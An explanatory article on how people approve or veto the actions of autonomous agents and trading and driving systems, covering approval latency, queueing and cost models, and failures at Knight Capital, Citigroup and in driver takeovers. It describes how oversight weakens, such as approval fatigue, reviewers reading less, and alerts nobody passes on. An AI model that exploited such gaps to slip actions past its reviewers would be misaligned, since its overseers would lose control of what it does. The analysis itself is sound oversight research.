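# Human approval of autonomous agents at speeds from milliseconds to hours

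## How long approval takes and what waiting costs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. Human approval is one way to keep an agent within bounds. A person looks at what the agent proposes to do and allows or refuses it. The idea is much older than language models. Engineers have worked on it for undersea robots, trading systems, vehicles and missile batteries. Time was a difficulty in all of them, because a machine can act within milliseconds and run all night, while a person needs several seconds to read a sentence and may be away when the request arrives.

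*Approval latency* is the time from an agent's request until a person's decision reaches the agent, including the wait before anyone looks at the request. The *time budget* is the time from when an action is proposed until it must happen or until nobody can prevent its harm. A person can approve an action beforehand only if the latency fits within the budget, and even then waiting has drawbacks.

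### One deletion, four arrangements

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's database and proposes to delete a table that no program seems to have read for months. But the finance team reads it once a year to prepare the tax return.

Under *synchronous approval*, the agent shows the command to an engineer at her keyboard and pauses all work, including the deletion, until she answers, which takes, say, eight seconds.

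Under *asynchronous approval*, the request arrives while the engineer is in a meeting. The deletion still waits for her approval, but the agent saves its state and shuts down, or does other work. She sees the request half an hour later. The table has been safe all that time, but the wait has slowed the agent's progress.

A *veto window* is a fixed period in which a person can cancel an action that will otherwise go ahead. For example, the agent announces that it will delete the table at three o'clock. If the engineer is still in her meeting at three and hasn't cancelled, the agent deletes the table.

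With *after-the-fact review*, the agent deletes the table immediately and records the deletion in a log, which the engineer reads in the evening. By then she can't prevent the deletion, but she can restore a backup if there is one and change what the agent is allowed to do in the future.

Both kinds of approval put a *human in the loop*, which means nothing happens until a person acts. A veto window puts a *human on the loop*, where the system acts by default and a person can veto, stop or correct it.

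Vendors of agent software use "asynchronous approval" for two opposite things. In some products, the action sits in a queue until somebody answers. In others, the agent has already acted, and the person "approves" a record of it. If the action was deleting the finance team's table, the table is already gone by the time the person sees the record. Only the queued kind is asynchronous approval in the strict sense, and the other is after-the-fact review. *Asynchronous oversight* is a fair name for both.

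After-the-fact review can be somebody's regular job. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor read anonymised conversation logs and commented on at least five conversations a week. The comments went into the assistant only once during the study, and the tutors stayed unsure whether their work changed anything. A sample of eight people at one university is too small to show how common that feeling is. But part of the cause is the timing of the review, since the student has already read a bad answer by the time a tutor sees it.

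### The step from approval to veto

The standard way of ranking such arrangements is a scale of ten levels of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people steer remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in a form that later authors often use, outlined below.

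| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then a single suggestion | Nothing |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
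| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person on request, or when the computer's own rules call for it | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The action goes ahead |

Levels 5 and 6 differ little in how much they automate. In both, the computer picks the action and a person can stop it, so an engineer who always paid attention would get the same results from either. If she is absent, busy or slow, a level 5 system waits for her approval, while a level 6 system goes ahead and deletes the table. Neither default is right in every case. Waiting is better for the deletion because nobody needs it today. But when the harm comes from failing to act, as with a missile already in flight, a system that must wait for approval may act too late if the approver is delayed.

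A single automation level is too crude to describe a whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The database agent might search logs and rank unused tables without asking anyone, which is high on the scale, but still be at level 5 for deleting a table. Most arguments about whether an agent "needs approval" are about carrying out the action.

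Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on the break between levels 5 and 6. They object that the scale treats this step as one more increment, although the person's causal role changes in kind. They define a human as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution, and call this a gate. A human is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default and she can prevent, modify or override the result. They call this a switch.

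By this test, an engineer who clicks "approve" on everything without reading is still a gate, because no deletion happens without the click. An engineer who watches a veto window and lets a deletion pass makes no causal difference to that deletion, though Baum and Laux add that her watching still matters because she would have stopped a bad one. If she vetoes a deletion, she is necessary to that outcome, just as she would be if she refused approval at a gate. The two arrangements differ when she does nothing, because the deletion then goes ahead under a veto window but not at a gate.

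Baum and Laux then divide the on-the-loop role by timing. In *synchronous* oversight, a person monitors the system in real time and can intervene at once. In *asynchronous* oversight, she reviews its operation periodically, through daily logs or weekly audits, and her corrections affect only its later behaviour. In *anticipatory* oversight, she sets limits in advance on what the system may do. This differs from ordinary design because she can revise the limits after inspecting how the system behaved.

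Baum and Laux use "asynchronous" differently from most people who work on agent software. Their distinction, which matters more than the word, is whether a person can still intervene before a decision takes effect. If decisions take effect only after a periodic review, they call the oversight "synchronous with latency", however long the latency is. The evening log is therefore asynchronous oversight in their sense, but the half-hour wait for the engineer is not. By their definitions, the engineer could also be said to be in the loop rather than on it if the agent cannot delete the table without her answer, because she is then a gate.

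One machine can combine all of these kinds of oversight. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The braking is over before she could correct it, but she can adjust how sensitive the brakes are before she sets off, which is anticipatory oversight of an action far too fast for approval.

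For agents, anticipatory oversight in practice means *pre-authorisation*, permission that a person gives in advance for a class of actions within stated limits. The simplest kind is a spending cap. Bautzer, in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, reports a survey of 46,000 retail bank customers by the consultancy McKinsey. Of those who used AI, 72% said they would let a banking agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap what it could approve on its own at $500. These are stated preferences, and most banks still block outside agents from authorising any transactions.

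Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the fullest argument that agents need this mode. Their example is an agent that sorts a research leader's messages, drafts routine replies, books meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. They argue that if she reviews each action, she is back to deciding item by item and loses the benefit of delegating, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she will miss a reply that discloses a colleague's unpublished results. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, let the agent run, then inspect the logs and revise the rules.

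Whether reviewing every action defeats the purpose depends on how much time the reviews take and what is at stake. Forty reviews an hour at 30 seconds each would take the research leader 20 minutes of every hour. That is too much for her, but it might be quite acceptable to a bank moving large sums. Baum and colleagues would keep human approval for some actions. The escalation conditions in their scheme specify when the agent must stop and ask, so a well-chosen rule reduces the number of approvals while keeping the important ones.

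Writers disagree about what "oversight" means. Baum and Laux reserve the word for a person who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and step in, so the engineer who clicks without reading is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate oversight from control. They count what people do operationally before or during the action as control, which includes approving the deletion. Legal texts have their own definitions.

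### Where the seconds go

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk against the goals of the oversight, and decides whether and how to intervene. An approval is easier to time if the loop is divided into smaller steps. The request has to reach the person, who has to notice it, understand it, judge it and respond, and the response has to travel back to the agent.

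An approver who is already looking notices a request quickly. In *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 people pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after a correction for equipment delays. If the approver isn't looking, noticing can take a whole afternoon, and no laboratory figure can predict how long.

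Choosing between responses takes longer than simply reacting. William Hick showed in *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952) that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of equally likely alternatives. A common form of Hick's law gives this time as a + b·log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of alternatives, a is a fixed delay and b is often estimated at about 150 milliseconds. Going from one button to two therefore adds roughly 90 milliseconds. A practised person can notice a prompt and press "allow" or "deny" in about a third of a second if the right answer requires no thought.

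Understanding a request is much slower. Marc Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies and put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about four words a second, so a 20-word request takes about five seconds to read. Commands and code are denser than prose and presumably take longer, although an expert may recognise a familiar command at a glance.

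These figures set a minimum time for a considered decision. Reading a 20-word request takes five of the engineer's eight seconds, and reacting takes about a third of a second, so she has under three seconds left to think about who might need the table. An approver who responds after one second has had time to read about three words. The time needed to judge a request isn't similarly fixed. Judging may be instant, or it may take minutes if she has to search through a year of access records.

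Transmission time is usually negligible, but a common exception is an agent that checks for answers only at intervals. Checking every five minutes adds two and a half minutes on average, even if the engineer replies at once.

A quick response from a reviewer is hard to interpret. It may mean that the request was clear and the reviewer alert, but it may also be a sign of *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests, most of them harmless.

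### What waiting costs the agent

Let w be the time an agent works between one request and the next, and L the approval latency. If the agent does nothing while it waits, the share of time it spends working is

w / (w + L).

An agent that works for 45 seconds per request and waits eight seconds for each answer spends 85% of its time working. If each answer takes 30 minutes, that share falls to 2.4%. A 20-request job takes about 18 minutes with the eight-second wait and more than ten hours with the 30-minute wait.

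By the same formula, an agent loses less time to waiting if it asks less often. If it bundles ten requests into one, it works for 450 seconds between waits, and even a half-hour latency leaves it working 20% of the time. The agent can also do other work while it waits, in which case the formula overstates the loss. This is the argument for asynchronous approval, and it holds only if the agent has work that doesn't depend on the answer.

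So far L has been a given. When several agents share a reviewer, it depends on how busy she is. Suppose that she can handle μ requests an hour and that λ requests arrive each hour. The average time from a request's arrival to its answer, with the review itself included, is

1 / (μ − λ).

At 30 seconds a review, μ is 120 an hour. The average latency is one minute with 60 requests an hour, five minutes with 108, and 30 minutes with 118. Going from 108 to 118 requests an hour, an increase of about 9%, makes the average latency six times as long because a reviewer who is busy 98% of the time has almost no spare time to clear a backlog.

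The formula makes assumptions that a real team will violate. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, that review times vary widely around their average (they follow an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer answers requests in order of arrival and never takes a break. It also assumes that the queue has been running long enough for the average latency to settle. Some violations shorten latency. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the latency at 108 requests an hour would be under three minutes instead of five. A small group of agents also can't build up a very long queue, since an agent that is waiting sends no new requests. Other violations lengthen latency, above all bursts, when agents that start at the same hour or hit the same fault all send requests at once.

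Adding a second reviewer to share a queue of 118 requests an hour cuts the average latency from 30 minutes to about 40 seconds, but leaves each reviewer idle about half the time. An organisation that wants quick approvals has to pay people to be available, and a manager who cuts one of the reviewers because they look idle will bring back the half-hour waits.

Researchers on robot teams call the number of agents one person can look after the *fan-out*. If each agent works for 45 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of review, two and a half agents keep one reviewer fully occupied. Running fifty agents per person would require fewer requests or less time to review each one.

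The reviewer can also shorten the queue by reading less, without anyone having to decide on it. This would count as an improvement under both formulas.

### What a gate has to earn

Acting first and correcting later has its own price. *Exposure* is the harm that builds up between the first wrong action and the moment the system stops. If the harm grows at a steady rate, then

exposure = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

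Suppose a faulty agent wrongly deletes one customer record a second. An alarm goes off after five minutes, the engineer takes two minutes to decide, and cutting off the agent's access takes another minute. By then the company has lost 480 records. If she had decided instantly, it would have lost 360. If the alarm had gone off after 30 seconds and she had still taken two minutes to decide, it would have lost 210. In this example, faster detection saves more records than a faster decision. If there were no alarm and she read the log eight hours after the deletions began, then took the same three minutes to decide and cut off access, the company would lose 28,980 records.

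The formula works for harm that accumulates. It doesn't help when an agent deletes a table, because the damage is immediate and a faster response can't reduce it. The options in that case are to require approval before the deletion or to keep a backup.

Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. Let q be the chance that an action is harmful and H the loss that nobody can undo afterwards. Let p be the *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions put to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. A gate pays when

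q · p · H > cost of delay + cost of review.

In an example with invented numbers, losing the table for good costs $50,000, the engineer catches half of the harmful deletions, her 30-second review costs $1, and leaving the agent idle for half an hour costs $5. If one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, the gate saves an average of $25 per request and costs $6, so it is worth using. At one in 10,000, it saves only $2.50, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is about one in 4,200. If the company keeps backups, so that a wrong deletion costs only $500, the gate saves 25 cents per request even when one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewing deletions afterward is the better choice.

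Because H counts only the loss that cannot be undone, a reliable undo function can speed up an agent more than a quicker approver can. The catch rate, p, is the term people are most likely to get wrong. Setting it at 1 assumes that a person who sees a harmful action always recognises it, and only measuring the catch rate can correct that mistake. The catch rate is also not independent of q, the average chance of harm per request. A team that requires approval for every trivial action lowers q, and it also lowers p by wearing out the reviewer.

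An *automated reviewer* is a program or model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. It adds little delay. If it works, adding human approval after it is worth the extra delay only if people stop enough of the harmful actions the reviewer missed, which are fewer and probably harder to spot.

The formula omits the losses caused when reviewers block harmless actions. It also treats a small chance of ruin as equal to a frequent small loss with the same average, which a company that could not survive the ruin should not accept. Because q is usually a guess, particularly for a new agent, there is reason to start with more gates than the formula justifies and remove them as records accumulate.

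Human review can easily cost more than running the model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, frequently account for only 20 to 25%, so oversight costs roughly three times as much as the model. For an agent that onboards new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. If the customer service agent is reviewed at a similar rate, checking every run would multiply its oversight costs by five to ten. These figures are best treated as rough, because McKinsey doesn't explain how it calculated the cost shares and sells advice on the subject.

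ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* describes a later McKinsey report that repeats the same shares and says banks could cut costs by more than half with measures that include checking a sample of outputs instead of every one. According to the report, in regulated work this decision affects compliance and risk as well as efficiency. The report also mentions evaluations in which, at worst, roughly one run in four gave a different answer to the same input, so a correct answer in the sample is poor evidence about the next run. Checking a random tenth of outputs gives a bank a decent estimate of its error rate over time, but it stops at most 10% of errors on average, however careful the reviewer is. To stop more without checking more, the bank would have to know beforehand which outputs are risky.

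## Limits and emergency stops in automated trading

Trading firms can't check everything their programs do either, and their programs are much faster. In share and futures markets, software usually decides how to split a large order, when to send each piece and at what price. Professional trading without such software is now an exception, according to the EU financial markets regulator's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026). When a program at the US broker Knight Capital went wrong in 2012, it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Approving them all at a third of a second per click, without reading them or taking breaks, would have taken one person more than 15 days.

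People still approve some orders. ESMA notes that a trader may have to authorise orders before they go to an exchange. But the trader often authorises a large *parent order*, which a program then splits into many small *child orders* that nobody looks at individually.

In automated trading, people now exercise most of their judgement outside individual trades. They set limits before trading starts, which is a form of pre-authorisation. They watch for alerts while the programs trade, and they keep a kill switch that can stop all trading at once.

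### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The main account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, the program that received parent orders and sent child orders to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders without end if anyone switched it on.

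In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing it on the eight SMARS servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one server, where the setting still activated Power Peg. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event. Human approval would also have been easiest at this stage, because the reviewer would have had until the market opened on 1 August.

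At about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the fault.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth kept trading on orders it had already filled. From 212 parent orders, SMARS traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

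At the open, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the software didn't enforce it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a block tied to that limit could have stopped the orders within about a second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for SMARS.

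The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, presumably because they suspected the latest change. Those servers still held Power Peg, so new parent orders then set off the same endless trading there.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute ($170,000 a second) over 45 minutes. This is only an average, since the failed repair made the problem worse partway through and the final loss presumably also depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares.

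In terms of the exposure formula, Knight detected a problem very quickly but took a very long time to decide what to do and stop. The SEC gives no time at which anyone found the cause, but staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market without knowing it. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it five minutes after the open would have limited the loss to about $50 million. SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so cutting it off would have had real consequences. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff had to weigh those consequences in the middle of an emergency. They understandably tried to repair it first.

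Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, the year before, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After-the-fact review can prevent the next failure only if reviewers look beyond the exact fault they found.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

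At Knight, people had to notice the fault, agree on a response and carry it out. Two years earlier, software at a futures exchange had detected a problem and responded automatically.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with markets already falling, a fund manager's program was selling E-minis, futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders first bought these contracts, then began selling heavily themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the limit that a person had set in advance let the program sell faster as the panic grew.

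The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary from FOW, gives the sequence. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buying interest rose, and prices steadied and began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling as prices rose, until 2:51.

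The pause did not require anyone to judge individual orders, work out which program was responsible, or decide whether its orders were a mistake. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and credits it with the rally that also restored balance in the share market. CME has an interest in that account, but slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented in May 2010 also date the rebound to the pause. This is only one event, and prices that had fallen so fast might have rebounded without a pause.

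Traders could hardly have formed a new view of the market in the time it takes to read 20 words, but their programs could recalculate prices, and someone already watching could cancel an order. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

The SEC and the exchanges tried a longer halt for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a 2010 pilot of *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading automatically after a large price move. If an S&P 500 share rose or fell by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. That is long enough for someone to read the news, check whether their firm's program is malfunctioning and, if so, switch it off.

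A halt doesn't undo earlier trades. After the crash, exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 of them as erroneous. Because a circuit breaker responds to prices, it can fail to stop a faulty program that loses money without moving prices far. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading. A 10% breaker would probably not have stopped Knight in most of the 154 stocks it traded.

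### A warning and a block at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. They typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. Two UK regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, each describe what followed in a *Final Notice* (2024).

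The trader checked the size of the order, but a data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price of one unit and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other boxes on the same screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warning messages, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Even at ten words each, the messages would have taken half an hour to read. A warning about the total value was at the bottom, and it didn't give a figure because of the missing data.

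The list mixed two kinds of message. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were *hard blocks*, which no trader could override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader could dismiss. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling down, and chose to override them. A last confirmation screen then gave a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA traced the order through the bank's systems:

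| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Stopped by soft blocks | 0 | $0 |
| Sent on after the trader clicked "OK" | 291 | $196bn |
| Refused by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

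By value, the hard blocks stopped 56% of the order and the soft blocks stopped nothing. A trader who heeds a warning doesn't end up in a regulator's notice, so these figures don't show how often warnings work in general. But synchronous approval clearly failed here, with plenty of time available. The trader was at the keyboard, nothing could reach the market without the trader's clicks, and the confirmation screen showed the enormous total. People who use AI coding tools also dismiss prompts, though usually with far less at stake than the $196 billion in this case.

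The hard blocks were also badly set. They applied to any single stock order above $2 billion, and London had no hard limit on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013. In 2022 that limit was $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the entire order. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million.

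The orders began trading at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader noticed wrong figures on a risk screen while checking a colleague's booking. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Detection took about ten minutes and stopping about three and a half, whereas Knight spent nearly all the time deciding and stopping. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. The loss could have been far larger, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the day, which gave the trader time to discover the mistake. The algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader cancelled.

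Two monitoring teams should have discovered the error sooner. Within six seconds the trading system generated 284 alerts, one for each stock order above $25 million. The desk that normally watched for them was on leave, and the covering desk didn't escalate them. Its staff were busy calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million.

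### What the rules require

Knight and Citigroup both broke rules that were already in force. Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with the first parts of it from July 2011.

In its 2013 form, the rule required a broker to set credit or capital limits for each customer and for itself, and to have controls designed to stop any order that would exceed those limits. The controls also had to stop apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The broker had to document the controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive had to certify every year that the controls complied with the rule.

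None of this requires a person to approve an order, but the limits have to apply before the order reaches the market. Knight's monitoring screen only displayed positions after the trades. The yearly certificate was also a weak safeguard in this case. Knight's chief executive had signed one in March 2012, less than five months before the failure, but because of a drafting error it didn't state that the controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

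The EU's equivalent is known as RTS 6, short for a regulatory technical standard whose full name is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. In the version that the UK kept after leaving the EU, the controls follow an order through the system:

1. Before an order leaves the firm, software blocks it if the price is outside a set range or if the value or volume is unusually large. The software also caps the number of messages that the firm can send to an exchange.
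2. A throttle counts how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff switches it on again.
3. During trading, the trader and a separate risk control function both monitor the algorithms. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
4. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. RTS 6 calls this *kill functionality*.
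5. After each trade, the firm continuously checks its exposure and compares its own records with those of exchanges and brokers.

Once a strategy reaches the set number of repeated executions, the throttle stops it until a human approves more trading. The human moves from supervising the strategy (on the loop) to authorizing it to continue (in the loop). A working throttle on SMARS, Knight's order router, would have stopped it from repeatedly filling the same 212 orders, however long Knight's engineers took to find the cause.

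RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds but requires people to respond only "as soon as possible", without defining that in seconds. Citigroup's 284 alerts appeared almost immediately but made no difference, because nobody who saw them passed them on.

A kill switch only cancels orders that haven't traded yet, so it wouldn't have reversed the trades Knight had already made. Stopping a program halfway can also be harmful, for example if a bank has sold shares to a client and its program is still buying them. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to test their arrangements every year.

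RTS 6 still requires human approval for some individual orders. If a pre-trade control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk management function has to verify it and a designated person has to authorise it. The firm can override the control only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. A person can carefully review a few such orders a day, but not millions.

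These rules have changed little. ESMA lists the same pre-trade controls in its 2026 briefing, and the FCA last updated its copy of the relevant chapter in October 2025. ESMA's briefing followed a review that found most firms had the controls, but their practices often diverged and weren't always robust. ESMA now says that firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. Traders shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that traders take an active step to override them, such as retyping the order details. Retyping is better than a single click, but it might not have prevented Citigroup's error, since a trader who typed 58 million into the same wrong box would have produced the same order.

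### AI that trades

Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU law behind it, addresses AI specifically, so ESMA applies the existing rules to AI in its non-binding briefing. If a program determines the timing, price or quantity of an order, this is algorithmic trading, even if a trader must authorise the order before it goes out. An AI agent that chose how many shares to sell would therefore bring its firm under RTS 6. If the agent only pointed out an opportunity and a trader then decided on the order and entered it by hand, the rules on algorithmic trading wouldn't apply.

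ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be difficult with a large language model. It says firms should consider retesting an algorithm after changes such as retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. People therefore review the model before trading and at intervals afterwards, as they do with other trading software.

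Hard blocks need no such explanation, because they work the same way whether a language model or a simple formula produced the order. But they catch only orders that are too large, too frequent or too far from the market price. They won't stop an agent from buying an ordinary amount of the wrong share. Numerical limits also suit trading unusually well because every order has a price and a quantity, while many actions AI agents take elsewhere have no comparable number. For example, the command that deletes the finance team's table looks much like one that deletes a table nobody needs.

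## Takeovers and remote confirmation in automated vehicles

If a moving car's software meets a situation it can't handle, someone or something still has to steer and brake until the car has stopped in a safe place. A broker, by contrast, can disconnect a faulty trading program and leave its remaining orders unsent.

Companies have divided driving between software and people in two ways. In the first, a driver sits at the wheel and must take control within seconds when the car alerts her or she notices a danger herself. In the second, nobody needs to be at the wheel. The car sends a question to a remote worker, possibly on another continent, and waits or keeps driving until the answer arrives. The time a driver has to take control depends on conditions on the road, and she may crash if she takes too long. A remote worker can answer late without causing a crash, as long as the car can operate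 safely in the meantime, but a waiting car may block a junction.

### How quickly drivers take over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has its own scale for automated driving. At SAE level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may look away until the car issues a *take-over request*. *Take-over time* is the time from that request, or from a critical event such as an obstacle appearing, until the driver first intervenes.

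Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers about 98 metres in the mean time.

Much of that range comes from how much time the drivers had. The slowest average comes from an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2018), who gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Across all the studies, drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Drivers with time to spare checked their mirrors or adjusted their seats first, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Takeovers will usually be slower in cars that allow more time.

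To isolate other causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Difference in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request with a sound instead of a visual signal only | 1.41 s faster |

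The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is a problem for the whole field, because most of the experiments tested the same people several times within a short period. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months is more like a participant facing their first takeover than their second.

There are other reasons to think that real takeovers are slower than 2.72 seconds. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and drivers may feel less need to hurry. The averages leave out drivers who never responded. Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers, such as someone who has fallen asleep, than on the average one. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not call any time budget safe. In earlier reviews that they summarise, Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) considered anything under seven seconds too short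 for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues (2017) thought ten seconds seemed adequate.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

These experiments stop timing at the driver's first input, often defined as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either before understanding what is ahead. Some of the studies found fast but dangerous responses, with violent braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a lot on their minds.

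A driver who has been supervising the car, or doing something else, may not know what the other cars are doing or what her own car has detected. She can have her hands back on the wheel well before she regains this awareness. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), she needs time to rebuild it, and a sudden failure of the automation may not leave her enough.

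*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a study by engineers at Volvo Cars, showed that even watching the road and holding the wheel isn't enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to deal with themselves.

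Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties did not prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues attribute them to mismatched expectations. The drivers saw the object but didn't understand they had to act, presumably because the car had handled everything else for half an hour.

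With 76 drivers, the true crash rate in this situation could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. The rate also covers only a single surprise, staged so that the car would do nothing. But the drivers had advantages over ordinary owners, since they knew they were in an experiment, had just heard the instructions, and had been supervising for only half an hour. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would have classed all 21 who crashed as attentive.

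### Tempe, 18 March 2018

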